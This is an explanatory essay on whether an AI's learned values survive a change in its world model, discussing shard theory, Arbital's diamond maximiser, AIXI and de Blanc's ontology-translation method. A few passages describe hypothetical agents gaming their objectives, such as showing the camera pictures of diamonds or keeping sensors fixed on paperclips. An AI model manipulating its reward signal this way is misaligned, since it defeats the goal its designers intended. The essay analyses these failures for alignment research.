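# Do Values Learned Early Carry Over to Later Scientific World Models?

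## What does the claim say?

A small child cares about her dog. She wants it fed, worries when it limps, and takes it out in the rain even when she would rather stay in. Some years later she learns at school that dogs are made of cells, microscopic living units that divide and die in enormous numbers. She still treats the dog the same way, though her understanding of what a dog is has changed a good deal.

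Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their makers intend) have asked why people go on caring about each other after learning that they are made of cells. They ask because an AI system might also come to care about something under one picture of the world and later adopt a different picture. In 2022 Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, claimed that learned values come to generalise across different ways of modelling the world well before the learner finds out about cells. If he is right, a learner that comes to care about people early should go on caring about them after its picture of people changes.

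An ontology is the set of kinds of things and variables that a learner uses to model the world. A young child's ontology includes dogs, people and doorbells, and a biologist's also includes cells and tissues. A world model is whatever a learner uses to predict what will happen, and it may draw on more than one ontology. A vet thinks about bacteria and white blood cells to predict that a dog's infection will spread, and about a frightened animal to predict that the dog will bite. Both predictions come from the same world model. The vet can also give both an everyday description of a situation, in terms of the animal, and a cell-level description of it, in terms of the animal's cells.

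An ontological shift is a change in the ontology a learner uses. Some shifts add finer concepts beneath the old ones, as when a child learns about cells but keeps the concept of a dog. Others replace an old concept. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but they dropped that concept when they began to explain burning with oxygen.

A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the learner does not observe directly but that explains what it does observe. The dog itself is latent. The child sees patches of brown and hears barking, and her model explains both by a single animal, which is still there when it is asleep in another room. She cares about that animal. If she cared only about the sight of it, a good film of the dog would do just as well. The difficulty starts here, because learning biology may change how her world model represents the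 animal, even though the dog looks the same to her.

Finally, a value is a learned influence on decisions that favours or disfavours some kind of thing or outcome. This deliberately modest definition suits shard theory, the account of how values form that Pope developed with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Introducing a podcast interview with Pope, Filan (2023) contrasted a ruthlessly coherent optimiser with a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. Under shard theory, values should be closer to the mishmash. In an exchange collected in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, Turner wrote that an agent has many goals, that different situations activate different ones, and that an observer can predict which by looking at what earned the agent reward in similar situations before. A value can therefore be dormant without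 being lost, as when a veterinary student who still cares about dogs feels nothing while looking at a slide of dog tissue.

Pope's claim concerns what a learner itself comes to care about, so "value learning" here means the process by which it acquires values of its own. In much writing on AI, the phrase instead means that a system works out what humans value from their choices or from what they tell it. An AI system could have an accurate, up-to-date theory of human values that had no influence on what it chose to do, just as a child can know that her grandmother adores the dog without caring about it herself.

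### Where the claim comes from

The example of the child and the dog is close to one of Turner's. In 2022 he observed that children do not stop caring about animals when they learn that animals consist of cells, and that physicists do not stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics. He was contrasting people with an imagined machine that wants diamonds but can no longer find any once its theory of physics changes. Learning about cells leaves the everyday concept of a dog almost unchanged. Quantum mechanics is a harder case because it challenges the assumption that the matter in a friend's body is always in one definite place, yet physicists seem to keep caring about their friends. Turner drew both cases from common experience, not from a study, and concluded cautiously that people "seem" to handle such shifts pretty well.

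*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) rejects one natural explanation for why values carry over to new world models, that evolution gave people a routine for it. Turner's reason is that genes cannot contain advance information about where or how a brain will store the concepts it learns. In the comments on the post, he applied this to dogs, writing that the genome does not specify the algorithms by which people "still love dogs after learning they are made of cells".

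Pope made this claim in a comment in that same discussion, replying to Oliver Sourbut. Sourbut had suggested that in an ontological shift, a learner just adds some new abstractions that happen to overlap with the ones it already has. He thought the brain probably represents cells and atoms in much the same way as ghosts, numbers and ecosystems, but admitted that the machinery that forms and handles these abstractions was "basically magic" to him.

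Pope replied that people mostly learn their machinery for handling abstractions, which he inferred from how much it varies from person to person. He argued that evolution did nothing special to make human values robust to ontological shifts, and that many types of learning process would probably arrive at the same robustness. He thought the key was that a learning system develops something more like a continuous distribution over ontologies than a single one, and can deploy it in different situations. Values therefore "learn" to generalise across ontologies, he wrote, "well before you learn that people are made of cells". He added that people seldom model one another as giant piles of cells, since doing so is usually pointless.

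Sourbut found the central part of this uncontroversial. He saw no reason why extra abstractions should interfere with values that rest on older ones, though he thought they could badly disrupt instrumental goals, those wanted only as a means to something else. He noted that people sometimes go through what looks like an ontological crisis, and guessed that they recover by identifying the more fundamental goals underneath. Turner objected that Sourbut's original suggestion did not explain how ontological shifts get handled and amounted to "somehow it happens".

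It is fair to judge Pope by that objection too. His comment does better than Sourbut's because he gives a cause, namely that values form in a learner that already has several ontologies. But the comment includes no experiment or worked-out argument, and none of the posts he published between December 2021 and February 2024 has the claim as its title. Anyone who wants to test the claim first has to break the paragraph into its parts.

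### The five parts of the claim

The comment contains at least five assertions, and any of them could fail while others held.

1. A learner has many ontologies at once.
2. Its values are the product of training across those ontologies, not within a single one.
3. This training happens before the scientific concepts arrive.
4. The values then extend to the scientific concepts.
5. All this holds for many kinds of learning process and needs no special machinery.

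A child plausibly has many ontologies. When the family packs the car, the child treats the dog as a bulky object with a size and a weight. At mealtimes the dog is an animal that can be hungry or ill, and for most of the day it is a companion with moods. These accounts use different variables and support different predictions. A sceptic could reply that the child has a single concept of a dog with many properties, and that talk of many ontologies merely redescribes this. That reply is hard to dismiss without a rule for distinguishing two ontologies from two aspects of one, and Pope's comment offers no such rule. His phrase "continuous distribution" makes ontologies even harder to count, because it suggests a range with no sharp boundaries.

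Pope uses the word "thus" to move from the point about many ontologies to the point about values, but the inference has a gap, because a learner can use an ontology in which its values play no part. A child who can read a map of her town may not care about the small square that stands for her own house. For values to be the product of training across ontologies, the child's concern for the dog must have shaped her decisions, and the results must have fed back into that concern, while she was thinking of the dog in each of these ways, whether as a load that might get crushed in the car, an animal that needs its dinner, or a companion that hates being left alone. This is a claim about the learner's history, which is difficult to check in a person but which an experimenter can control in an artificial learner.

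The timing matters because a value can only carry over to a world model learned after it. Suppose a child of vets hears about blood cells from the age of two. If she later cares about what happens to the dog's cells, she may have learned to do so directly, so her case is little evidence about whether a value acquired under one description reaches another. For most children the order is clear enough, because they learn about cells later, at school. It is much less clear for a neural network trained on novels and biology textbooks in the same run.

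The claim depends mostly on its extension to scientific concepts. The everyday ontologies all represent the dog as a unit, while the cell-level description lists only cells. Practice with several ontologies might make it easier for a value to carry over to another, much as a person who speaks three languages tends to learn a fourth more easily. But a value that transfers smoothly from "animal" to "companion" has not yet been tested on a description in which the learner must assemble the object from its parts.

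Pope's closing remark, that people rarely think of one another as piles of cells, makes this part harder to assess because it offers a rival explanation. If the girl never thinks about cells when she decides whether to feed the dog, then her value survives because she doesn't use the new ontology in the decision, not because her value has extended to it. Both explanations may be true of people, but they lead to different predictions about a learner that does use the finer description when it acts.

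The last part has the widest scope and matters most for AI. Evidence from people alone could not establish it, since humans are one kind of learner with one evolutionary history. If children's values extend to cell-level descriptions only because of some inherited feature of the human brain, everything Pope says about how a child learns could be correct without giving any reason to expect the same of an artificial system that lacks the feature.

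### What "generalise" could mean

The claim's meaning also depends on what counts as success. "Generalise" can mean three things here, and a learner may achieve one without the others.

The least demanding version of the claim is that the value still guides action in ordinary situations. After the biology lesson the girl still feeds the dog. Turner's examples of children and physicists show only this much, because nobody in them has to act on a description in terms of cells or quantum states. This is still a real achievement, since the imagined diamond-seeking machine fails at it. But it may be easy for people, because everyday descriptions remain the practical ones for a human mind. Another commenter on Turner's post pointed out that this depends on computing power. A person treats a coin toss as a matter of chance, but a mind that could calculate the spin and the air currents would have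 good reason to do so and predict how the coin lands. Such a mind might also find it worthwhile to model people in finer detail, and its ordinary situations would then differ from those in which its values formed.

A stronger meaning is that the value attaches to its object under the new description, which writers on the subject call rebinding. Suppose the girl, now a student, reads a laboratory report which says only that one type of cell is destroying another faster than the body can replace it. If she works out that the report describes a dog dying of anaemia, and wants to prevent it as she would if she saw the animal collapse, her value has rebound. It has not if she understands the report completely but it doesn't affect her decisions, even if she treats the dog at home tenderly. To test for rebinding, an experimenter has to leave out the everyday description, because a report headed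 with the dog's name would let her respond through the old concept alone.

The most demanding meaning is that the value gives the right verdict on borderline cases that only the new description reveals. Suppose the dog dies and a laboratory keeps some of its skin cells alive in a dish. The girl wanted her dog to live, and almost everyone would say that she has not got what she wanted. But a learner could have rebound its value to "living cells of this dog", and nothing in its earlier experience would have exposed the mistake, because the dog and its living cells had always been found together. A puppy cloned from one of those cells is a harder case, and people who loved the same dog might well disagree about it. People never needed the everyday concept of a dog to settle such questions, so in these cases "right" needs a standard that the child's early experience may not supply.

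## Why might a new world model break an agent's values?

The simplest example of a value breaking involves an imaginary machine whose goal a programmer writes by hand. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes a diamond maximiser, which is meant to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. This goal is crude but seems clear, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to (sharing electrons with) four other carbon atoms. The ontology identification problem is how to connect such a goal to the contents of the machine's world model so that the machine keeps pursuing the same thing when the model changes.

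Suppose the programmer knows about atoms but not what is inside them. She builds a world model in which every atom is a basic item with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. She writes a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Hers counts the items of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other items of type 6.

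This works until the machine learns nuclear physics and replaces its model with a more accurate one that describes protons, neutrons and electrons. The world holds as much diamond as before, but the new model contains no items of type 6. The utility function therefore returns zero for every future, however much diamond it contains, and the machine no longer has a reason to make any.

A chemist in the same position would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital called the search for a general rule that does this the utility rebinding problem, and reported no known candidate formula. The programmer could write in the nuclear definition by hand, but that would protect the machine only until physicists found something beneath protons and quarks. The problem may also arise without new physics,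 because a machine that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has also changed its ontology. Arbital predicted that discoveries of that kind would come much sooner.

A machine can ask its programmers what to do when its goal stops making sense only if it can find them in its new model. If its instructions describe the programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model doesn't include carbon atoms, it can't identify the programmers or the diamonds.

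### AIXI and the atomic computer

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is a mathematical ideal of an agent. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats as the main difficulty with the idea, but theorists use it to study what would go wrong even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

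AIXI has no trouble with ontological shifts. Its reward arrives as an input, like a camera image, and that input stays the same whatever AIXI comes to believe about physics. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, found this solution unsatisfactory because people who build a machine care about the changes it makes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the machine may learn to manipulate the signal. If AIXI's goal were to see diamonds, it could succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

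A programmer also can't tell AIXI to value the diamonds themselves. Each of AIXI's explanations is an arbitrary computer program that predicts AIXI's inputs. The programmer knows what the predictions mean because they have to match the camera's input, but no general rule will locate a diamond inside the program. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals, but its utility functions still score histories of actions and observations, in which diamonds appear only through what the agent observes.

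Arbital's AIXI-atomic avoids this problem by considering only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms, so the diamond count can run directly on each one. The thought experiment also assumes that the agent's physics reproduces everything the programmers had observed when they built it, that the universe contains a single sealed computer on which the agent runs, and that the agent knows how to convert simulated light falling on its webcam into webcam data. These assumptions remove most of the other difficulties so that the thought experiment can focus on the ontology.

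In our universe, AIXI-atomic would eventually observe quantum effects. It could not adopt quantum mechanics, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the agent's simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. This is the correct inference for an agent that can conceive only of atoms, though it looks silly from outside. AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise the diamond in the universe it believes surrounds the computer. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would actually do. Still, there is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamonds.

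Turner's diamond-seeking machine, which he called latent-diamond-AIXI, fails less visibly. It can consider any computable hypothesis, and it calculates utility by searching its top 50 hypotheses for atomic representations of diamonds and adding up what it finds. Once enough evidence favours theories without basic atoms, none of the 50 contains such a representation, and every course of action may have a value of zero. In that case, the machine still picks an action that is optimal by its own standard, because all the actions are tied.

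A little arithmetic shows how the two failures are related. Suppose an agent thinks it 99.9 per cent likely that the universe consists of quarks, in which case its utility function returns zero whatever it does, and 0.1 per cent likely that the universe consists of basic atoms. If D(a) is the amount of diamond that action a would produce in an atomic universe, the expected utility of the action is

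0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × D(a).

Only D(a) varies between actions, so the agent bases every decision on a possibility it considers remote. AIXI-atomic gives quark universes zero probability, but Arbital pointed out that it would behave the same way if it believed in them and was indifferent to everything that happened there. Either way, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Turner's machine considers only its top fifty hypotheses, so once the atomic ones rank lower than that, D(a) disappears from the sum and every action scores the same.

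### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed keeping the old utility function and translating the new model's states into the old model's states, on which that function is defined. He did this for small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Both the move and the observation can involve chance.

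Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. In the old model, a matrix T₀ˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A₀ gives the probabilities of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. The translation, φ, takes a state of the new model and returns a probability distribution over states of the old one. It is a stochastic map, which means that it can answer "probably this state, possibly that one". The agent then values a new state s by the average utility of the old states that might correspond to it:

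(U∘φ)(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o).

Everything now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone had labelled their states, and he wanted two nearly identical models to match up nearly state for state. He therefore introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (it need not be an exact inverse), and looked for the pair of maps that best lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. It should also be able to translate a new state into an old one and predict the right observation. The same should hold in the other direction. The pair φ and φ⁻¹ minimises the total disagreement:

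Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the distribution Q approximates the distribution P, added up over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the two agree exactly. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two observation terms, but the matrices would then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and his explanation in words has no such factor.)

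De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that location has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searched for φ by starting from random values and making small improvements. Different runs gave different answers, and the matrix below is from the best of ten. Each column shows which old locations a new location corresponds to, and the last row shows the result of applying the agent's utility function.

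| Old location | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end), utility 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, utility 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, utility 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end), utility 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility in the new model, U∘φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end corresponds entirely to the old right end, so its utility is 1 × 1 = 1, and every other location gets 0. The agent walks to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

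The matrix also shows what the method uses to match locations. The right end looks different from every other location in both models, so translating it any other way would predict the wrong view. New locations 2 and 4 look identical, but the method can distinguish them because a step left from location 2 reaches the left end and a step right from location 4 reaches the right end. New location 3 is two steps from each end. No location in the old corridor was, so φ divides it almost equally between the two old locations in the middle.

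If the agent's goal had been to stand at old location 3, the new utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, giving the centre of the corridor about half the maximum utility. Nothing in the method shows that this value is right. De Blanc observed that translating in one direction and then back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but an agent that starts at new location 3 has only a 28 per cent chance of returning there after translation into the old model and back.

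The corridor is an easy test in other ways. The agent can see when it has reached its goal, whereas an agent looking for diamonds could mistake a convincing piece of glass for one. The shift also adds only one location of a familiar kind. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ in difficulty, including changes in a model's level of detail. A method that can handle a fifth location may not help when an agent's new model breaks atoms into smaller parts.

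De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and he left open how to handle continuous models or the replacement of an agent's sensors. The sensor question matters for Pope's claim because φ relies on both models predicting the same kinds of observation. A child who looks at a cell through a microscope for the first time makes a kind of observation her old model of the dog never had to predict.

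The method also needs a utility function U that covers every state of the old model, which de Blanc's programmer supplies by hand. A value in Turner and Pope's sense may not apply to most states and may respond to several representations of the same thing, so there may be no U to combine with φ. De Blanc suggested that researchers study how people reinterpret their values in new ontologies, and Pope's comment is in effect one answer.

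*Extension & Universality* (2015) proposes a different condition for when the learner keeps its old concepts and adds new ones. The function that computes values should extend to the larger ontology but keep giving the same answers wherever the old concepts apply. This suits the child who learns about cells. But many extensions would satisfy the condition, and it does not settle whether a diamond maximiser should count carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, or how far concern for people should extend to chimpanzees.

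### The assumption behind the failure

The diamond maximisers fail because each one's value is defined in terms of a single, fixed representation. Learning more causes the failure, because the agent then either discards that representation or has to distort its beliefs to keep it, and the value has no other connection to real diamonds. De Blanc's φ restores the connection afterwards, but the value itself is still defined only in the old model.

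A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the whole problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach that would be hopeless for any goal that mattered. A system that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process to redefine the concept under a new theory of physics. The commenter thought it more likely that the system's beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed.

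This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, and it is similar to Pope's claim. But it mainly concerns how a system keeps track of what a concept refers to, not whether the concept affects the system's decisions. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond example was a strange way to approach it.

Arbital's suggested repairs also give up the fixed representation. One is a program that searches the agent's current model for things that fit a structural description, such as an object bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, and runs again whenever the model changes. Another identifies diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. Either would let the agent find diamonds again in a new model, provided that the model is orderly enough to search. AIXI's models are arbitrary programs and lack that order, so Arbital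 proposed restricting the agent to a language of causes and categories in which "diamond" might appear as its own category.

### Maps with several levels

An agent with limited computing power would not model everything in atomic detail. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond maximiser would probably have something like a map with several levels, and would think about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. The vet thinks about a dog and its bacteria in the same way. If a utility function could use such a map, a change at one level might not affect how it applied to the others. But Arbital said that nobody had yet proposed a formalism for probability theory with multi-level maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

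Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed the same difficulty in *Embedded World-Models*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They thought that standard probability theory doesn't explain very well how an agent should move between a rough model and a more accurate one, especially when the two contradict each other. They also suggested that people fare better than the diamond maximiser because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. This explanation is simpler than Pope's, because a value could survive in this way after training in a single high-level ontology. But it covers less, since it doesn't explain what happens to values when the high level itself changes, which Demski and Garrabrant said they would also like to know.

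Research on causal abstraction has formalized parts of the problem by studying when a coarse model of causes and effects is faithful to a detailed one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) offered several precise definitions of this relation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes a version in which a map takes low-level variables to high-level ones, and interventions at the two levels must have matching effects. For instance, if a physicist heats a gas, a model based on temperature and a model based on particles should predict the same change in pressure. The match need not be perfect, and *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses an error measure for how far the two models differ.

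Causal abstraction keeps the levels in separate models. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) puts them into one and shows why the usual causal diagrams cannot do this. For example, a gas's temperature depends on the average energy of its particles, and a slightly unreliable thermometer measures that temperature. Once the temperature is known, the individual energies give no further information about the reading. The temperature also adds nothing once the energies are known, because it can be calculated from them. The reading still depends on the gas, and no causal diagram can represent all of these facts at once. A factored space model can, because it treats both the temperature and the energies as functions of a set of independent background factors.

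An agent would also have to discover the higher levels for itself. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* illustrates one obstacle with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, so a learner that identified it with particular squares would soon lose track of it. The cells that make up a dog also change over time. In *Condensation*, a 2025 essay, Demski described Sam Eisenstat's theory of how a learner might organise information into latent variables. Eisenstat proved that two nearly ideal ways of organising the same information must roughly correspond, which makes translation between them possible, but his theory doesn't account for the computation required. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives other conditions under which one learner's latent variables must be functions of another's.

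So Arbital's remark is out of date about how levels relate, but none of this work provides the hoped-for utility function to attach to the map. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, comes closer. It presents a theory of agents that do not give themselves a privileged place in the universe. Such an agent's hypotheses can describe physics in quite different terms, and its goals depend on which computations the universe runs. Whatever a new theory says the universe consists of, the question of which computations take place in it still makes sense, and Kosoy and Appel claim that this avoids ontological crises.

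The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism required, roughly, that more computation always be at least as good as less. This made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, though people can easily imagine worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes that requirement. A designer would still have to specify which computations count as a dog or a diamond, and the agent's values still rest on one fixed ontology, that of computations, into which the theory translates every other.

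## How could values learned early extend to concepts learned later?

In Pope's account, a value survives a new ontology mostly because of what happens years before the person learns it. A child, for example, knows her best friend as a face across the classroom, a voice on the phone, the team's goalkeeper, and a weight on the other end of a see-saw. She makes decisions about her friend using each of these descriptions, and reward shapes those decisions, so she comes to care about her friend under all of them. When she later learns about cells in biology, she adds one more description to a range that her concern already covers.

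CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) outlines how reward might extend early values to later concepts. When a child sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre activates. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this creates an influence on her decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In his interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes values, rather than the thing a learner values. The child ends up caring about her friend rather than the activity of her own reward centre.

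Pope added that thoughts can activate a value, as sights can, and that anything that reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding too. For example, a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat comes to like the sound. Thinking of a plan that would hurt her friend can therefore activate a child's concern, even when the friend isn't there.

### Continuous ontologies

In a comment in a different discussion, Pope used his idea of a distribution over ontologies to explain how a new ontology arises when a student learns quantum mechanics. Her distribution "extends its support to a new region", so it gives some probability to an ontology she could not use before. She does not switch from a classical ontology to a quantum one. Such extensions happen throughout learning, so Pope expected her existing values to keep working after this one. The child made a small extension of this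 kind when she first understood that the voice on the phone was her friend.

The argument works best when each new ontology is close to one the learner already uses, but Pope gave no way to measure how close two ontologies are. In a later thread about whether goals survive such changes, one commenter complained that people badly underestimate the size of the step to quantum mechanics. On the commenter's reading, quantum mechanics replaces a single history with many, each with its own weight, which is a bigger change than replacing solid objects with forces. Practice at recognising a friend's voice may not prepare a learner well for a change that large.

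In his longer comment, Pope also imagined a neural network with three layers, trained with rewards for manipulating people, helping people and solving maths problems. Each layer handles only one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer that produced the rewarded behaviour. The maths layer never comes to value helping people, because training can only give a layer a value by changing that layer. Likewise, if the child's cell-level description runs on separate machinery that no rewarded decision has ever used, that machinery cannot have acquired her concern for her friend. Pope thought that real networks specialise much less strictly than this, so his mechanism depends on how much machinery the new description shares with the old ones.

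Pope also did not expect old values to settle every new question. Someone whose rules against stealing and killing give her little guidance in choosing between charities may consider adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much happiness as possible. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing. Pope described moral philosophy as a kind of negotiation, in which a person adopts a new value only after restricting or adjusting it so that it does not conflict too badly with the old ones. If decisions about cells work this way, the learner acquires a new value constrained by the old ones, rather than extending an old value to cells.

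A critic of shard theory raised the related problem that some shards may be simple if-then habits rather than preferences. Others may apply to only one part of the world model and have several equally reasonable translations to another. For example, the child's habit of saving her friend a seat at lunch has no obvious equivalent at the level of cells.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A learner gets a reward of 10 whenever it visits a friend who is ill. It can find out that she is ill from her pale face, from her hoarse voice, or from her absence from goal. Each of these descriptions activates a feature of its own, and all of them activate a shared code that means "my friend is ill". The value that the learner gives to a visit is

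V = w + uᵢ,

where w is the weight on the shared code and uᵢ is the weight on the feature of whichever description the learner is using. All the weights start at zero. After each visit the learner compares V with 10 and changes both weights by the same small fraction of the difference.

Whatever w gains, one of the other weights gains too, so w always equals the sum of the others. Learning stops when V is 10 under every description, which requires all the uᵢ to be equal. With n descriptions, w is therefore n times as large as each uᵢ, and the two add up to 10:

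w = 10n/(n + 1) and uᵢ = 10/(n + 1).

Now the learner reads its first blood test. This cell-level description has a new feature with a weight of zero, so it can get value only through the shared code. If the blood test is linked to the code with strength k, the learner values a visit at k × w.

| Everyday descriptions (n) | Weight on shared code (w) | Value after blood test, fully linked (k = 1) | Value, half linked (k = 0.5) | Value, separate (k = 0) |
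|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

Suppose the visit requires a bus journey whose tedium counts 6 against going. A learner that has known its friend under three descriptions, and whose blood-test description links fully to the code, will make the journey. A learner that knew only her face will stay at home even with a full link, because half of its concern depends on the face. The arithmetic supports this part of Pope's claim, that experience under many descriptions moves the value away from any one of them and onto what they share.

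But the last column contains only zeros, and more early experience wouldn't change that, so Pope's mechanism needs something else to create the link. Prediction is the obvious candidate. Pope told AXRP that the brain tries to predict all its senses at once and over several timescales. A blood test helps predict that a friend will look tired next week, so a learner that wants accurate predictions has a reason to connect the two. But it might make the connection only when it is working out what the blood test implies, and not when it is deciding what to do that afternoon.

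The example also assumes that the value attaches to the shared code as readily as to anything else. Pope described a case from language model research in which this assumption often fails. A model may already represent whether one sentence logically implies another before researchers train it to judge exactly that. After training, it may instead rely on how many words the two sentences share, so it scores perfectly on the training examples and fails on new ones. Whether this happens depends on the examples the researchers choose. Pope cited the case to show that networks represent the same thing in several ways at once, which supports his claim. But it also shows that a learner can have the right concept without basing its decisions on it.

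### Frozen and co-trained value functions

In the example, the shared code stayed the same while the learner studied biology. If learning changes that code, the result depends on whether the value function changes too. A frozen value function keeps its weights from some early point, while a co-trained one keeps adjusting them as the representation changes.

Suppose that the code for "my friend is ill" is an arrow of length 1, and that the value function, whose weights point in the same direction, gives it a value of 10. As the learner studies biology, the arrow turns. If the value function stays frozen, it returns 10 × cos θ after a turn of θ degrees. This is 8.7 at 30 degrees, 5 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, even though the friend is just as ill. If the learner instead refits the weights to match the arrow after every 10 degrees, the value never falls below 9.8. These numbers are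 also invented, but the example shows why it matters to Pope that ontologies change gradually. Small changes leave the old value function nearly right, which gives the learner time to correct it.

The diamond maximiser's handwritten utility function was fixed from the start. Some alignment researchers have argued that nobody will build an advanced AI this way, at least for complicated goals. They give the example of a machine meant to value paperclips. If its utility function scores sensor readings, paperclips count only while the sensors detect them, so the machine may spend its time keeping its sensors pointed at them. Adding a new sensor could also break the function. If the function instead scores the machine's internal picture of the world, the programmer has to know in advance how a mind much more intelligent than hers will represent a paperclip. The researchers concluded that advanced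 AIs with complicated goals will have to learn their utility functions from examples. They expected a function learned by the same kind of network as the world model to generalise about as well as the system's other abilities. They admitted that values might generalise much worse, but saw no clear evidence that they would.

A developer might train a function on thousands of examples, then freeze it while the rest of the system goes on learning. Co-training requires the function to keep learning too, and it needs a source of corrections to indicate that the turned arrow still stands for a friend worth visiting. A child gets those corrections by spending time with her friend, but a machine that no longer receives rewards or feedback has nothing to guide changes to its weights.

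If circumstances start to reward something else, the corrections will move a co-trained function away from the original value. Learned functions are also reliable only near the examples that formed them. Pope described a classifier that researchers had trained on about 200 examples to judge whether text sounds positive. Someone who searched all possible sentences for its highest score would probably find nonsense. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans does something similar, and a new ontology gives it more unfamiliar plans to search.

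### Turner's argument from the genome

Pope's view that learners need no special machinery rests mainly on Turner's argument about the genome. Turner compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. She might plan to look inside the trained network and count the trees in its world model, but before training she can't tell where in the network the concept of a tree will form or how the network will encode it. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position, because the cortex, where he places most of a person's world model, probably starts out close to random. Genes can wire a circuit to the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, which are always in the same place, but not to the thought of a friend or to the moment when a person adds the concept of a cell to her world model.

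Perhaps the concept of a person forms in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, so genes could direct a circuit there. Turner replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit aimed at the usual place would miss the concept in their brains, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces in sighted people. Pope said on AXRP that blind people's moral values hardly differ from sighted people's, though he cited no study. If he is right, either no such circuit exists or it does little to make people care about each other.

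In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. He lowered that second estimate to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces, and Lehrman answered that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg.

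In October 2024, Turner raised his estimate tenfold, to 30 per cent, because of gradient routing, a way of training neural networks in which the engineer controls which parts of the network each piece of training data can change. This lets the engineer make an ability form in a chosen region. If the genome can steer learning in the brain in a similar way, concepts might form in roughly predictable places after all, and genes could connect circuits to them in advance. Turner said it was unclear whether the genome can or does do this. Since he changed his estimate because of a technique for artificial networks rather than a discovery about brains, the change mainly shows how much the original argument relied on nobody being able to think of a method.

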